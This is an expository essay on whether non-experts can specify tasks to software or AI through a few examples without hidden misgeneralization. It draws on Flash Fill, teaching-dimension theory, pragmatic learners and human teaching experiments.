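# Can Non-Experts Specify What They Want Through a Few Examples Without Hidden Misgeneralization?

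## What is specifying by example, and how can it go wrong unseen?

In specifying by example, a person shows a computer system a few cases of the result they want, and the system works out a rule for the rest. Someone reformatting a column of dates might type the first two in the new style, and someone who wants to keep abuse out of their comment section might mark a handful of comments as unwanted. The method suits non-experts, meaning people who know what they want but have no training in programming or machine learning, because they only have to give the right answer in particular cases. But a few examples rarely narrow the possibilities to one rule. Two rules can fit every example yet give different results on a case that turns up a month later, and until then the person cannot tell from the results whether the system has picked the wrong one.

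People reach for examples because they can often recognize a right answer more easily than they can say what makes it right. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied help forums for Microsoft Excel, where office workers ask volunteer experts for a formula or a script. The commonest way for them to state their problem was to paste in some inputs with the outputs they wanted. Designers of interfaces call the underlying principle recognition over recall. *DimSteer* (2026) applies it to writing with language models: a writer may never think to ask for a less deferential email, yet pick that version out on sight. In the interviews behind *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), one participant described opening a search box and staring at it, and all 12 clicked on suggested options in their first round instead of typing. (Some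 of what people pick out this way they had not wanted until they saw it, as *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) points out.)

Specifying by example has spread to tasks where people struggle to put what they want into words. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build personal filters for YouTube comments. The participants found labelling examples the easiest way to begin when their preferences were intuitive but ill-defined. A personal writing style is even harder to put into an instruction, so in *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave language models five samples of an author's prose and asked for more in the same style. The writing system in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) supplies four samples, along with a written profile of the author's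 style. People don't write down their household habits either, as *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out, and *EgoAsk* (2026) describes robots that infer where things go from a small number of the owner's examples.

### One example, several rules

Suppose a spreadsheet has 400 names in a column. Next to "Ada Lovelace" the user types "A. Lovelace" and lets the software fill in the rest. At least four rules reproduce what the user typed:

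| Rule | Ada Lovelace | Grace Hopper | Ludwig van Beethoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter "A", then the second word | A. Lovelace | A. Hopper | A. van |
| Initial, then the second word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | L. van |
| Initial, then the last word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | L. Beethoven |
| Initial, then everything after the first word | A. Lovelace | G. Hopper | L. van Beethoven |

A rule that agrees with every example so far is an *interpretation* of the examples, and the set of all remaining interpretations is the *version space*. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives the definition in one line. Let *H* be the set of rules the system is able to consider and *E* the examples, each a pair of an input *x* and an output *y*. The version space is then the part of *H* that is consistent with *E*:

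V(E) = { h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in E }

Each new example can only remove rules from this set. Typing "G. Hopper" next to "Grace Hopper" eliminates the first rule in the table and leaves the other three. Typing two hundred more two-word names would eliminate none of those three. "Initial plus second word" and "initial plus last word", for instance, give the same result for every two-word name and differ only on a longer name, such as "Ludwig van Beethoven".

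*Task ambiguity* occurs when more than one interpretation of the task fits what the user has provided. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from ambiguity in a single input. In "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task of finding whom "her" refers to is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed to do it. In the list of names, each name is clear, but the user could have more than one task in mind.

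The software must still put something in Beethoven's cell. Because the examples fit all three remaining rules, the software chooses among them using its *prior* (also called *inductive bias*), a built-in tendency to favor some interpretations over others before it has any examples. A prior is unavoidable, and the method works only because of a good one. But part of the resulting rule therefore comes from the software's makers or its training, and nothing on the screen shows which part.

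### Flash Fill

The best-known product of this kind is Flash Fill, which Microsoft released with Excel 2013. It uses *programming by example*, in which software writes a small program from sample inputs and outputs. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues call it the first mass-market product to use this method. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* traces the feature to a flight in December 2009, when a businesswoman asked Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher who knew almost nothing about Excel, how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names.

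When the user types one or two finished cells, Flash Fill offers to complete the column. It does this by searching for a program in a small purpose-built language, which has operations for cutting out pieces of text and joining them together. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, written by the researchers who developed it, describes the procedure. For each example, the software computes the set of all programs that turn that input into that output. It then intersects the sets for similar examples, ranks the programs that are left, and runs the top one on the other rows. The sets are enormous (Mayer and colleagues mention 10^30 programs), so the software stores them in a compressed form that takes advantage of the parts the programs share.

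The ranking is a prior that people can read. It favors programs with fewer pieces, on the principle that the simpler explanation is usually correct. It also favors copying a piece of the input over printing a fixed string, and broad classes of character over narrow ones. On the name list, the preference for copying counts against the rule that always prints "A". The ranking helps less with Beethoven, because neither "second word" nor "last word" is simpler in the published language. Both are the same expression with a different number, 2 when counting from the left and −1 when counting from the right.

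In Gantenbein's article, Gulwani illustrates the problem with "Rick Rashid" turned into "Rashid, R", where the "R" could come from either name. This ambiguity is real but harmless, because almost any other name on the sheet reveals it. Whether to take the second word or the last word as the surname matters for far fewer names, but it is a worse ambiguity because the two rules can give the same results for hundreds of rows before they differ. The number of interpretations left in the version space is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which depends on how rarely those interpretations disagree and whether the user is looking when they do.

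### Errors seen, overlooked and hidden

Some mistakes are easy to see. In Microsoft's tutorial for Flash Fill, the software fills a column of dates and gets the month wrong, putting 02/27/1974 where 05/27/1974 should be. The presenter notices and types a second date correctly, and the software then corrects the column. In the same tutorial, the software also gets names without a middle initial wrong, and another correct example fixes those too. This is how the method is intended to work: the user sees an error and gives another example.

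Other mistakes are visible on the sheet, but nobody reads them. A user who checks only the first screenful will miss "L. van" for Beethoven in row 212. John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, called Flash Fill a "controversial" feature for this reason. In a passage quoted by Mayer and colleagues, he wrote that most of the extracted data would be fine, but a few cells could be wrong, and users would find them only by reading the results very carefully. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) quotes his prediction that many users would "look at a few 'flash filled' cells, and just assume that it worked". This is an expert's judgement based on preliminary tests, without a count of how often it happens. Le and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, share the worry. They describe Flash Fill as built for people with a small number of rows who can glance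 down the column, and say that this becomes cumbersome or impossible on a larger spreadsheet.

*Hidden misgeneralization* occurs when the system adopts an unintended rule that gives right results on everything the user has seen and wrong ones elsewhere, so even a careful reader of the whole column would miss it. Let h\* be the rule the user intends, ĥ the rule the system has adopted, and *S* all the cases whose results the user has had in front of them, read or unread. Then ĥ and h\* agree on every case in *S* but disagree on some case outside it that the system is later given. In the name list, all 400 people have two-word names and every cell is correct, but the saved rule fails when someone later adds a one-word name such as Beethoven.

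One of the forum threads that Gulwani studied ended this way. A user wanted to extract items like 865-000-0000 from messy lines of text. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, which failed on the second kind of line. The next worked outward from the first hyphen and failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. It worked on the whole sheet, the user was satisfied, and the thread closed. Gulwani observes that the expert could just as well have required digits in those places, or required the first three characters to be 865. All of these programs may give identical output on this user's data, but they can differ on new lines. If a line had the code 423, the version fixed to 865 would find nothing, and if a customer were named "GEDA-ANN-MARIE", the version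 that accepted any character would return "EDA-ANN-MARI". The user had checked properly, but which of these errors could occur depended on a choice the expert made without mentioning it.

An overlooked error and a hidden one are hard to tell apart on a sheet of forty thousand rows, which nobody will read. More careful checking can still catch an overlooked error, but not a hidden one, because no result is wrong yet. A user who checks everything and finds it correct will reasonably trust the rule more.

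### The same gap in newer systems

Spreadsheets now also take requests in ordinary language, through tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini in Google Sheets, which *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among many. Examples are still used, since users can put them directly in a language model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. When the model uses those examples without being changed itself, this is called *in-context learning*. This method has no list of candidate programs and no published ranking, and the prior is whatever training left in the model.

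A stronger learner does not close the gap between the examples and what the user wants. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked language models to write programs that rearrange tables, given one example of a table before and after. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 79.7% accuracy on unseen tables in a single attempt, against 57.1% and 47.3% for two conventional programming-by-example systems. It still often wrote wrong programs for ambiguous tasks, including some where a human engineer might have understood what was meant. Those cases suggest a mismatch between the model's prior assumptions and people's, which better models may well narrow. But when two people could give the same examples while wanting different things, even a perfect learner cannot tell from the examples alone which result is wanted.

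*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot whose user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. From these four placements, a language model infers that the user sorts by color, with light clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then assigns black socks to the closet. The rule is sensible and fits all four placements, but a person who keeps all socks in the drawer and sorts only shirts by color would have made the same ones.

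Examples of what someone likes to read can be ambiguous in the same way. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys articles about tennis. This person may follow professional tennis or want to improve their own serve, and a few sample articles might not show whether they would also like tennis satire.

### What counts as success

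The test of a specification has to be whether the system does what the user would endorse on cases the user never looked at, since every rule in the version space agrees with the examples. Li and colleagues formalize nearly this standard. They treat the user's preferences as a function *f* from inputs to decisions and the trained system as another function, and measure the average distance between the two over some population of inputs. They also measure the time and effort the user spent on the specification. In their experiments, the user and the model independently judge a set of held-out cases, and the score depends on how well the model predicted the user's judgements. In the filter study, Wang and colleagues likewise had each participant label 100 comments before building anything, so that each filter could be tested against its own maker's judgement.

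However, an average can hide a misgeneralization that affects only rare cases. In a population of 400 names, a rule that fails only on Beethoven gives the result the user wants 99.75% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what the rule is for, since a payment to the wrong account matters much more than a misprinted name badge. If the test set is drawn from the same ordinary cases as the examples, it may not include Beethoven, and the rule will then get a perfect score.

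The word "endorse" also needs some care, because people may not know which output they want until they see some. Many people would hesitate between "L. Beethoven" and "L. van Beethoven" if asked how to shorten "Ludwig van Beethoven", and they probably weren't thinking about Dutch surnames when they gave their one example. But they can tell that "L. van" is wrong when they see it.

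## How few examples can be enough, and under what assumptions?

A handful of examples can leave just one interpretation if the person chooses them well and the software considers only a limited family of rules. Suppose a manager wants software to flag expense claims from a certain amount upward, somewhere between $0 and $1,000. If the manager labels randomly chosen claims, the software needs on the order of a thousand of them to place the cut-off to within a dollar. If the software chooses the claims, halving the remaining range each time, it needs about ten. A manager who knows that the cut-off is $250 can specify it with two examples, an unflagged claim of $249 and a flagged claim of $250.

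*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison with a cut-off between 0 and 1. Machine teaching is the study of how someone who knows a rule should choose examples so that a learner arrives at it. The teacher need not be able to write the rule down.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, gave the count of necessary examples a formal definition. Let *C* be the family of rules that the learner considers. A *teaching sequence* for a rule *c* is a list of labelled examples that *c* fits and no other rule in *C* fits, so it shrinks the version space to a single interpretation. The *teaching dimension* of the family is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

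TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |T| : T is a teaching sequence for c }

The definition must rule out codes. A teacher and a learner could agree beforehand to number all the rules and objects, and the teacher could then convey rule 17 by showing object 17, whatever its label. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the sequence to work for every learner that chooses only rules that fit the examples. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of the learner's prior.

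### Five examples of a house

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz use a robot called Simon and 24 paper cutouts, which come in four colors, three shapes and two sizes. An object is one cutout placed above another, so there are 24 × 23 = 552 possible objects. Each has six features: the color, shape and size of the top and bottom cutouts. The rule to teach is HOUSE, a pink triangle on top of a square. Only the top color, top shape and bottom shape matter, and 16 of the 552 objects qualify.

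Simon considers only rules that require particular values for some features and ignore the rest. A person who knows this can teach HOUSE in five examples:

| Top piece | Bottom piece | HOUSE? | What the example settles | Interpretations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle | Large yellow square | Yes | No feature can require a different value | 64 |
| Small pink triangle | Small green square | Yes | Both sizes and the bottom color are irrelevant | 8 |
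| Large orange triangle | Large yellow square | No | The top must be pink | 4 |
| Large pink circle | Large yellow square | No | The top must be a triangle | 2 |
| Large pink triangle | Large yellow circle | No | The bottom must be a square | 1 |

After the first example, each of the object's six features may be required or irrelevant, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. The second object is also a HOUSE but differs in three features, so the rule cannot require any of those three, and 2³ = 8 rules remain. The last three examples are *near misses*, negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single respect that matters. The orange triangle differs from the first object only in its top color. Four of the eight remaining rules ignore top color and would accept it, so the answer "no" eliminates them.

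Here, one positive example can rule out any number of irrelevant features at once, but a negative example can prove at most one feature relevant. If the person had changed the top color and the top shape in the same example, "no" would have shown only that at least one of them mattered, and six of the eight rules would still have been possible.

Goldman and Kearns proved that the shortest teaching sequence for a rule of this kind, with *r* relevant features out of *n*, has min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. Their proof covers yes-or-no features, and Cakmak and Thomaz apply the result to features with several values. The r + 2 examples are two positive examples plus one near miss for each relevant feature. If every feature is relevant, a second positive example isn't needed to rule out irrelevant ones, so one positive example and *n* near misses are enough. The hardest rules in Simon's family therefore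 take seven examples, and HOUSE takes five.

The proof that no smaller set of examples is enough also shows how an unintended rule can still fit the examples. With only one positive example, a rule that adds an irrelevant requirement, such as "and the bottom must be yellow", fits them all. If the person gives fewer than *r* negative examples, we can choose one relevant feature on which each negative example fails and form a rule that requires only those features. This rule rejects every negative example and accepts every positive one, but it has fewer requirements than the rule the person meant.

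As long as at least one feature is irrelevant, the number of examples needed does not depend on the total number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, three of them relevant, the first positive example leaves 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 interpretations. A second positive example that changes all 17 irrelevant features leaves 8, and three near misses leave 4, 2 and 1, so five examples still suffice. If the person overlooks one of the 17, two interpretations remain at the end. Teaching with so few examples therefore requires careful attention to the features that the person does not care about, and most of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants stopped teaching with more than one interpretation left.

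### Shared features and a small family

The five examples work only if the person and the learner describe objects by the same features. Suppose Simon also registered which half of the table an object stood on, and the person built all five examples on the left. Both "HOUSE" and "HOUSE on the left" would fit the examples, even though the person had followed the recipe. Simon might adopt the second, and nobody would notice until someone built a house on the right. It is worse if the person cares about a feature Simon does not register, such as whether the triangle sits centrally on the square. No number of examples will help then, because the intended rule is outside the family.

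Zhu and colleagues note that the classic teaching dimension assumes a teacher who knows the learner's whole set of possible rules. In other settings, the teacher must also know how the learner calculates. In one of their cases, the learner fits a straight line through the origin, with a fixed penalty that pulls the slope toward zero. A teacher who knows the penalty can compensate with an exaggerated example. To teach a slope of 1 to a learner with a penalty of 1, the teacher shows the point (1, 2). A learner with a penalty of 2 would infer a slope of 2/3 from the same point.

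The family of rules also has to be small. Simon has five options for the color of each piece (four colors, or any), four for its shape and three for its size, so his family contains (5 × 4 × 3)² = 3,600 rules. But there are 2⁵⁵² ways to sort 552 objects into houses and non-houses, a number with 167 digits. Simon classifies a new object by a majority vote among the remaining rules, and if he allowed all 2⁵⁵², every vote would be a tie. Riddle (1998) notes in a discussion of learning without bias that each unseen object divides the remaining rules exactly in half. Simon would therefore need labels for all 552 objects to identify the rule.

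Even a small family of rules can take many examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe one that contains the rule "every object counts" and, for each object, the rule "every object except this one counts". On Simon's table that makes 553 rules, far fewer than 3,600. Yet teaching "every object counts" would take all 552 examples, because each example eliminates only the rule that excepts that object. If the learner drops "every object counts" from the family, one example is enough to teach any of the other rules, namely the excepted object labelled "no". Ordinary requests can present the same difficulty, since someone who wants a rule to hold without exceptions can show this by example only by going through the possible exceptions one at a time.

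Software that writes programs in a general-purpose language can't rely on the intended program belonging to a small family. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that infinitely many such programs fit any finite set of examples. The number of questions their system needs depends on how plausible the intended program is under its prior.

### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

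Goldman and Kearns set a demanding standard by requiring success with every learner that fits the examples. A learner that always adopted the narrowest fitting rule would have learned HOUSE correctly from the two positive examples alone, since the near misses serve only to exclude broader rules. A learner can also need fewer examples if it treats the person's choice of them as evidence. A person who wanted a broader rule would probably have shown something else.

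This reasoning has an exact form in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a rule *h* after the examples *d*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, and the sum runs over all the rules *h′* that the learner considers. P(d | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the person would give these examples if they wanted rule *h*. It depends on how people choose examples. If they pick objects at random and then label them, the likelihood is the same for every rule that fits. The examples then eliminate the rules that don't fit, and the rest keep their relative prior probabilities. If people instead draw at random from the objects that the rule accepts, any particular object it accepts is more probable under a narrow rule, because there are fewer objects to draw from.

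Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, replace chance with a teacher who tends to choose whatever will lead the learner to the right rule:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the rule, and as α grows the teacher comes closer to always picking the best. The learner then uses this teacher as its likelihood:

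P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Each formula contains the other. Shafto and colleagues begin with randomly chosen examples and apply the two formulas in turn until the probabilities stop changing. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) stop after one round. They start with a literal learner, which considers only whether a rule fits the examples. They then model a teacher who chooses examples for that learner, and finally a second learner that expects such a teacher.

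Ouyang and Frank's rules are *regular expressions*, patterns that match some strings of characters and reject others. One rule matches zip codes, meaning exactly five digits. Of its two competitors, the first matches any five characters and the second matches any number of digits. For a minimal version of the calculation, suppose the three rules have equal prior probability, α is 1, and the person can show only one matching string, chosen from 12345, k7#qz and 902. The person shows 12345, which fits all three rules. The string k7#qz fits only the five-character rule, and 902 fits only the any-number-of-digits rule.

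| | Exactly five digits | Any five characters | Any number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal learner's probability after 12345 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a helpful teacher of this rule shows 12345 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability for the learner that expects help | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The middle row comes from the teacher formula. Someone who wants "any five characters" could show 12345, which would give the literal learner a one-in-three chance of being right, or k7#qz, with which the learner would be certain to be right. The teacher chooses each example in proportion to these probabilities, 1/3 and 1, and so shows 12345 a quarter of the time. Multiplying the middle row by the equal priors and rescaling it to add up to 1 gives the bottom row. The probability of the five-digit rule has doubled without another example, only because the learner considered what the person did not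 show. With a more helpful teacher (α = 2), it would rise to 5/6.

Ouyang and Frank then tested both learners on examples from 39 online workers, most of whom had never programmed. The literal learner's accuracy was 0.25. The learner that expected help matched that at its least favorable settings and reached 0.8 at best. This was a proof of concept on an easy task, since each learner chose among only three rules, the right one and two similar ones that the researchers had devised. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the literal learner's 0.25 is a weak baseline. The learner that expected help also had a good description of its teachers, because the researchers used examples that people had actually given to build the set a teacher might choose from.

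### Two experiments with people

Goldman and Kearns calculate that it takes six points to teach a rectangle on a grid to any learner that fits the examples. Two are opposite corners inside the rectangle, and the other four are just beyond each side. When people teach each other, two points can convey a good approximation. Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 undergraduates. Eighteen first acted as teachers, seeing a rectangle and marking points to help someone else infer it. When they marked two points, they strongly favored corners for points inside the rectangle and places near the boundary for points outside.

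These 18 students and 26 others then guessed unseen rectangles from points they were told a teacher had chosen. When shown two points inside the rectangle, both groups tended to draw a tight rectangle with the points near its corners. The remaining 29 students picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, and showed no such tendency. People evidently infer more from an example when they think someone chose it for them. But when one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had already been teachers drew the rectangle with the inside point near a corner.

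*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) tested whether people find it easier to instruct software that makes pragmatic inferences, the linguistic term for what listeners infer beyond the literal meaning. If two cartoon faces wear glasses and one of them also wears a hat, "the one with glasses" refers to the face without the hat, because a speaker who meant the other would have mentioned the hat. Similarly, someone who shows the strings 0000 and 0010 could want strings ending in 0 or any string at all. In a small worked case with four possible rules and four possible strings, a literal program gives these two rules equal probability. The pragmatic program gives "ends in 0" a probability of 0.66, because a person who wanted any string would have had reason to show one ending in 1.

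The study had 30 participants, who worked with strings of 0s and 1s and a set of 350 regular expressions. The screen showed them a target expression and explained it in words. They typed example strings, and after each one the program displayed its current guess. Every participant tried to convey four targets to two programs. One program was pragmatic, and the other picked at random among the expressions that fitted the examples. Participants didn't know which was which. Half of them could give only positive examples, and the other half could also give negative ones.

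| Examples allowed | Pragmatic program | Literal program |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 57 of 60 targets conveyed | 29 of 60 |
| Positive and negative | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Overall, participants needed a median of two examples per target with the pragmatic program and five with the literal one. The table shows that the pragmatic program helped most when participants could give only positive examples. No positive example can exclude a broader rule, because the broader rule accepts everything that the narrower one does. People using the literal program without negative examples therefore sometimes got stuck, and in 23% of those tasks they ran out of positive examples to give. When they could also give negative examples, the literal program did almost as well as the pragmatic one. Assuming a helpful teacher therefore largely replaces negative examples, which participants said were harder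 to think of. Even when they could give both kinds, they gave the pragmatic program nearly five positive examples for every negative one.

This is good evidence that the method saves effort, but weaker evidence about non-experts. Twenty-six of the 30 participants were master's or doctoral students, and 13 had used regular expressions for at least two years. More importantly, participants could compare the program's guess with the target and carry on until the two matched. Someone who could not write the expression in the first place would have no such target to compare it with, and might well stop at a wrong guess that fitted all their examples. Random choice is also a weaker opponent than a tuned ranking like Flash Fill's. (The researchers could not simply prefer the shortest expression, because the shortest one accepts every string and so fits any set of positive examples.)

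The scale was small because the program calculates from a table showing which expression fits which string, and with 350 expressions and 2,047 strings the table already has over 700,000 cells. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) states more generally that the method applies wherever a computer can effectively list both the programs and the examples.

### When the user is not teaching

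Suppose a shop owner wants an online form to accept order numbers with any number of digits, and types 12345 because that is the latest order. With the three rules from the zip-code case, a literal learner still gives each rule a one in three chance, and the even split is a sign that the rule is undecided. The learner that assumes examples are chosen to help gives "exactly five digits" a two in three chance, because someone who wanted any number of digits would probably have shown a different string. If the form adopts that rule, it works until order 100000, which has six digits. This hidden misgeneralization occurs because the learner treats an example chosen for convenience as if it had been chosen to show the rule.

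People make the same mistake in experiments. Shafto and colleagues asked 28 students to choose three lines, from 27 of different lengths, that would teach someone the usual range of lengths. Almost half chose a short, a medium and a long one. The researchers then showed 84 other people three lines each and asked which new lines belonged to the same category. Some people saw lines that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were random. People generalized most narrowly when they saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them. Random lines tend to cluster in the middle of the range, and these people apparently took the shortest and longest lines they saw as the ends of the range.

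Software designers therefore have to decide which mistake to risk. A learner can expect teaching from a person who is not teaching, or it can take a careful teacher literally. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the first mistake is never the better one to make. Let H₁ be a person who teaches and H₀ one who simply acts, let R₁ be a learner that expects teaching and R₀ a literal one, and let U be how well the pair does together. Then:

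U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has three steps. R₁ is defined as the best response to a person who teaches, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal learner, R₀, does. A person who teaches adapts to R₀, so they do at least as well with it as a person who does not teach. R₀ is the best response to a person who does not teach, so R₁ cannot do better with that person. Therefore, on any task, no pairing does worse than the one in which the learner wrongly expects teaching.

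In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether grass is off limits. The person stays on the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is teaching, it becomes confident that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed. But someone who is just walking may take the pavement for no particular reason.

Milli and Dragan also ran both kinds of learner on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online workers moved through a grid with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or lost them points. Some workers earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a second person would learn from their route, and they earned that person's points as well. As the theory predicts, the learner that expected teaching did worse with the first group than the literal learner did with the second. But the learner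 that expected teaching did no better than the literal one even with the second group, who were trying to teach. It did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Milli and Dragan found evidence that the cause was variation in how much people teach, which hurts the learner that relies on teaching more than it hurts the literal one. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. A crude model of teaching was not the cause, since the researchers used one that earlier work had fitted to these same workers' behavior. Mistakes may also be a problem. In Ouyang and Frank's study, people gave 6.6% of their example strings the wrong label, and the researchers suggest that such mistakes could especially hurt a learner that takes every example as deliberate.

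People could correct the learner in the regular-expression study but not in the grid experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Vaithilingam and colleagues' participants could see each wrong guess and respond with another example, so a mistaken inference took only a little time to correct. In the grid, workers moved without any feedback from the learner, and the learner's guess was final.

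## Which examples do non-experts choose?

People who specify by example nearly always begin with a clear case of what they want. They then find it harder to vary everything that doesn't matter and to choose negative examples that each isolate one thing that does matter.

### Clear cases first

In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people on a university campus to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then showed the robot one photograph at a time and told it whether the object was graspable, using as few photographs as they thought necessary. The participants did not know that the robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing.

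Participants could have marked the cut-off on this scale with two cards, the objects on either side of their own dividing line, just as claims of $249 and $250 specify a cut-off for expenses. But none of the 31 participants began in or around the region where their labels changed. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. They showed about eight cards on average. When the researchers asked why they hadn't started near the dividing line, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

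Fourteen participants then used what the researchers call the *extreme strategy*, taking cards from both ends of the ruler and working inward. Another 14 used the *linear strategy*, moving along the ruler mainly in one direction. The remaining three used the *positive-only strategy*, showing the robot only objects it could grasp. The division is rough because the researchers assigned most people to the first two groups by whether their first two cards had different labels.

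All three teachers who gave only positive examples were among the 16 people who could speak freely. These three explained to the robot why each object was graspable, and may have felt that the explanation made negative examples unnecessary. The other 15 people could say only "graspable" or "not graspable", and all of them used both labels. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but chance alone would put all three in the first group about one time in eight.

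People start with a positive example just as often in other tasks. Cakmak and Thomaz had 24 people teach the robot Simon the HOUSE rule (a pink triangle on top of a square) without advice on how to teach, and 22 started with a house. In the regular-expression study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, participants who could give both positive and negative examples started with a positive one in 86.6% of tasks.

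### Why a clear case can be a good start

Starting at the extremes looks wasteful if the learner already knows which scale matters. But a learner that doesn't know what "graspable" means could see a toothbrush and a building and adopt a rule about color, weight, material or any other feature that differs between them. Khan and his co-authors suggest that people allow for this, perhaps without realizing it, and show that starting at the extremes then makes sense.

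In their model, each object has *d* features with values between 0 and 1. Only the first feature matters, and the true dividing line is at 1/2. The learner picks at random among the rules that divide objects at some point on a single feature and fit the examples. Suppose the teacher shows one positive example, with value *a* on the relevant feature, and one negative example, with value *b*. Any dividing line between *b* and *a* fits, so the rules that fit on the relevant feature span a length of *a* − *b*. The two objects also have different values on each irrelevant feature, and any line between those values fits too. Let *c* be the total length of the gaps on the irrelevant features.

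A rule that divides the relevant feature at θ misclassifies a fraction |θ − 1/2| of all objects, and a rule about an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time. Averaging over all the rules that fit gives the learner's expected error, or *risk*, after two examples:

R = [ (1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c ] / [ 2(a − b + c) ]

If the teacher pays no attention to the irrelevant features, the gap on each one averages 1/3, so *c* is about (d − 1)/3. The best choice of examples then depends on the number of features:

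| Number of features | c | Risk with extreme examples (a = 1, b = 0) | Risk with boundary examples (a and b close to 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | Near 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.31 | Near 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.44 | Near 0.50 |

With one feature, boundary examples leave only rules that are almost exactly right. With ten features, almost none of the rules they leave use the relevant feature, so the learner will almost certainly pick a rule about an irrelevant feature and do no better than a coin toss. If the teacher chooses extreme examples instead, a quarter of the remaining rules use the relevant feature. Those rules are wrong 25% of the time on average and the others 50%, so the expected error is 1/4 × 0.25 + 3/4 × 0.50 = 0.4375, only slightly better than a coin toss. Two examples teach such a learner very little, however the teacher chooses them.

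Further examples tend to eliminate rules based on irrelevant features, which gives the teacher less reason to stay at the extremes. With two objects that have different labels, some rule about each irrelevant feature always fits. With four objects, two of each kind, a given irrelevant feature has a 1 in 3 chance of still separating the positive objects from the negative ones. That chance falls to 1 in 10 with six objects and 1 in 35 with eight. For ten features, the best value for the positive example moves from 0.94 in the first pair to about 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 in the next three, and the negative example moves inward by the same amounts from the other end.

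The model therefore gives a good reason for the extreme strategy, although the researchers devised the model after seeing what people did. It doesn't explain the linear strategy, which was equally common. It predicts that people would start at the boundary if the objects had no irrelevant features, but Khan and colleagues left testing this for later work.

Someone who starts with clear cases still needs to add examples near the boundary. A manager who wants claims above $250 flagged might show the software a $20 claim without a flag and a $900 claim with one. These examples make it fairly clear that the amount matters, but the software could still put the cut-off at $460. It would classify both examples correctly, and the error would not show until a claim for $300 passed without a flag.

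### What people forget to vary

Only two of the 24 people who taught HOUSE gave a positive example that changed all three irrelevant features at once. Most of the group's positive examples gave Simon new information, but about two-thirds of those ruled out only one feature.

People spread out their examples when they can see the range of possibilities. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, showed 24 adults a species of imaginary alien whose members varied gradually from one form to another, and asked which ones they would use to teach a trainee. When they could choose only one, people most often picked the alien in the middle (26.4% of the time), and picked each end 12.5% of the time. When they could choose two, the most popular choice was the two ends, and with three it was both ends and the middle. But the researchers had shown them the whole range. Someone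 specifying a task on their own has to realize which ranges exist, including any they have never considered because they care so little about them.

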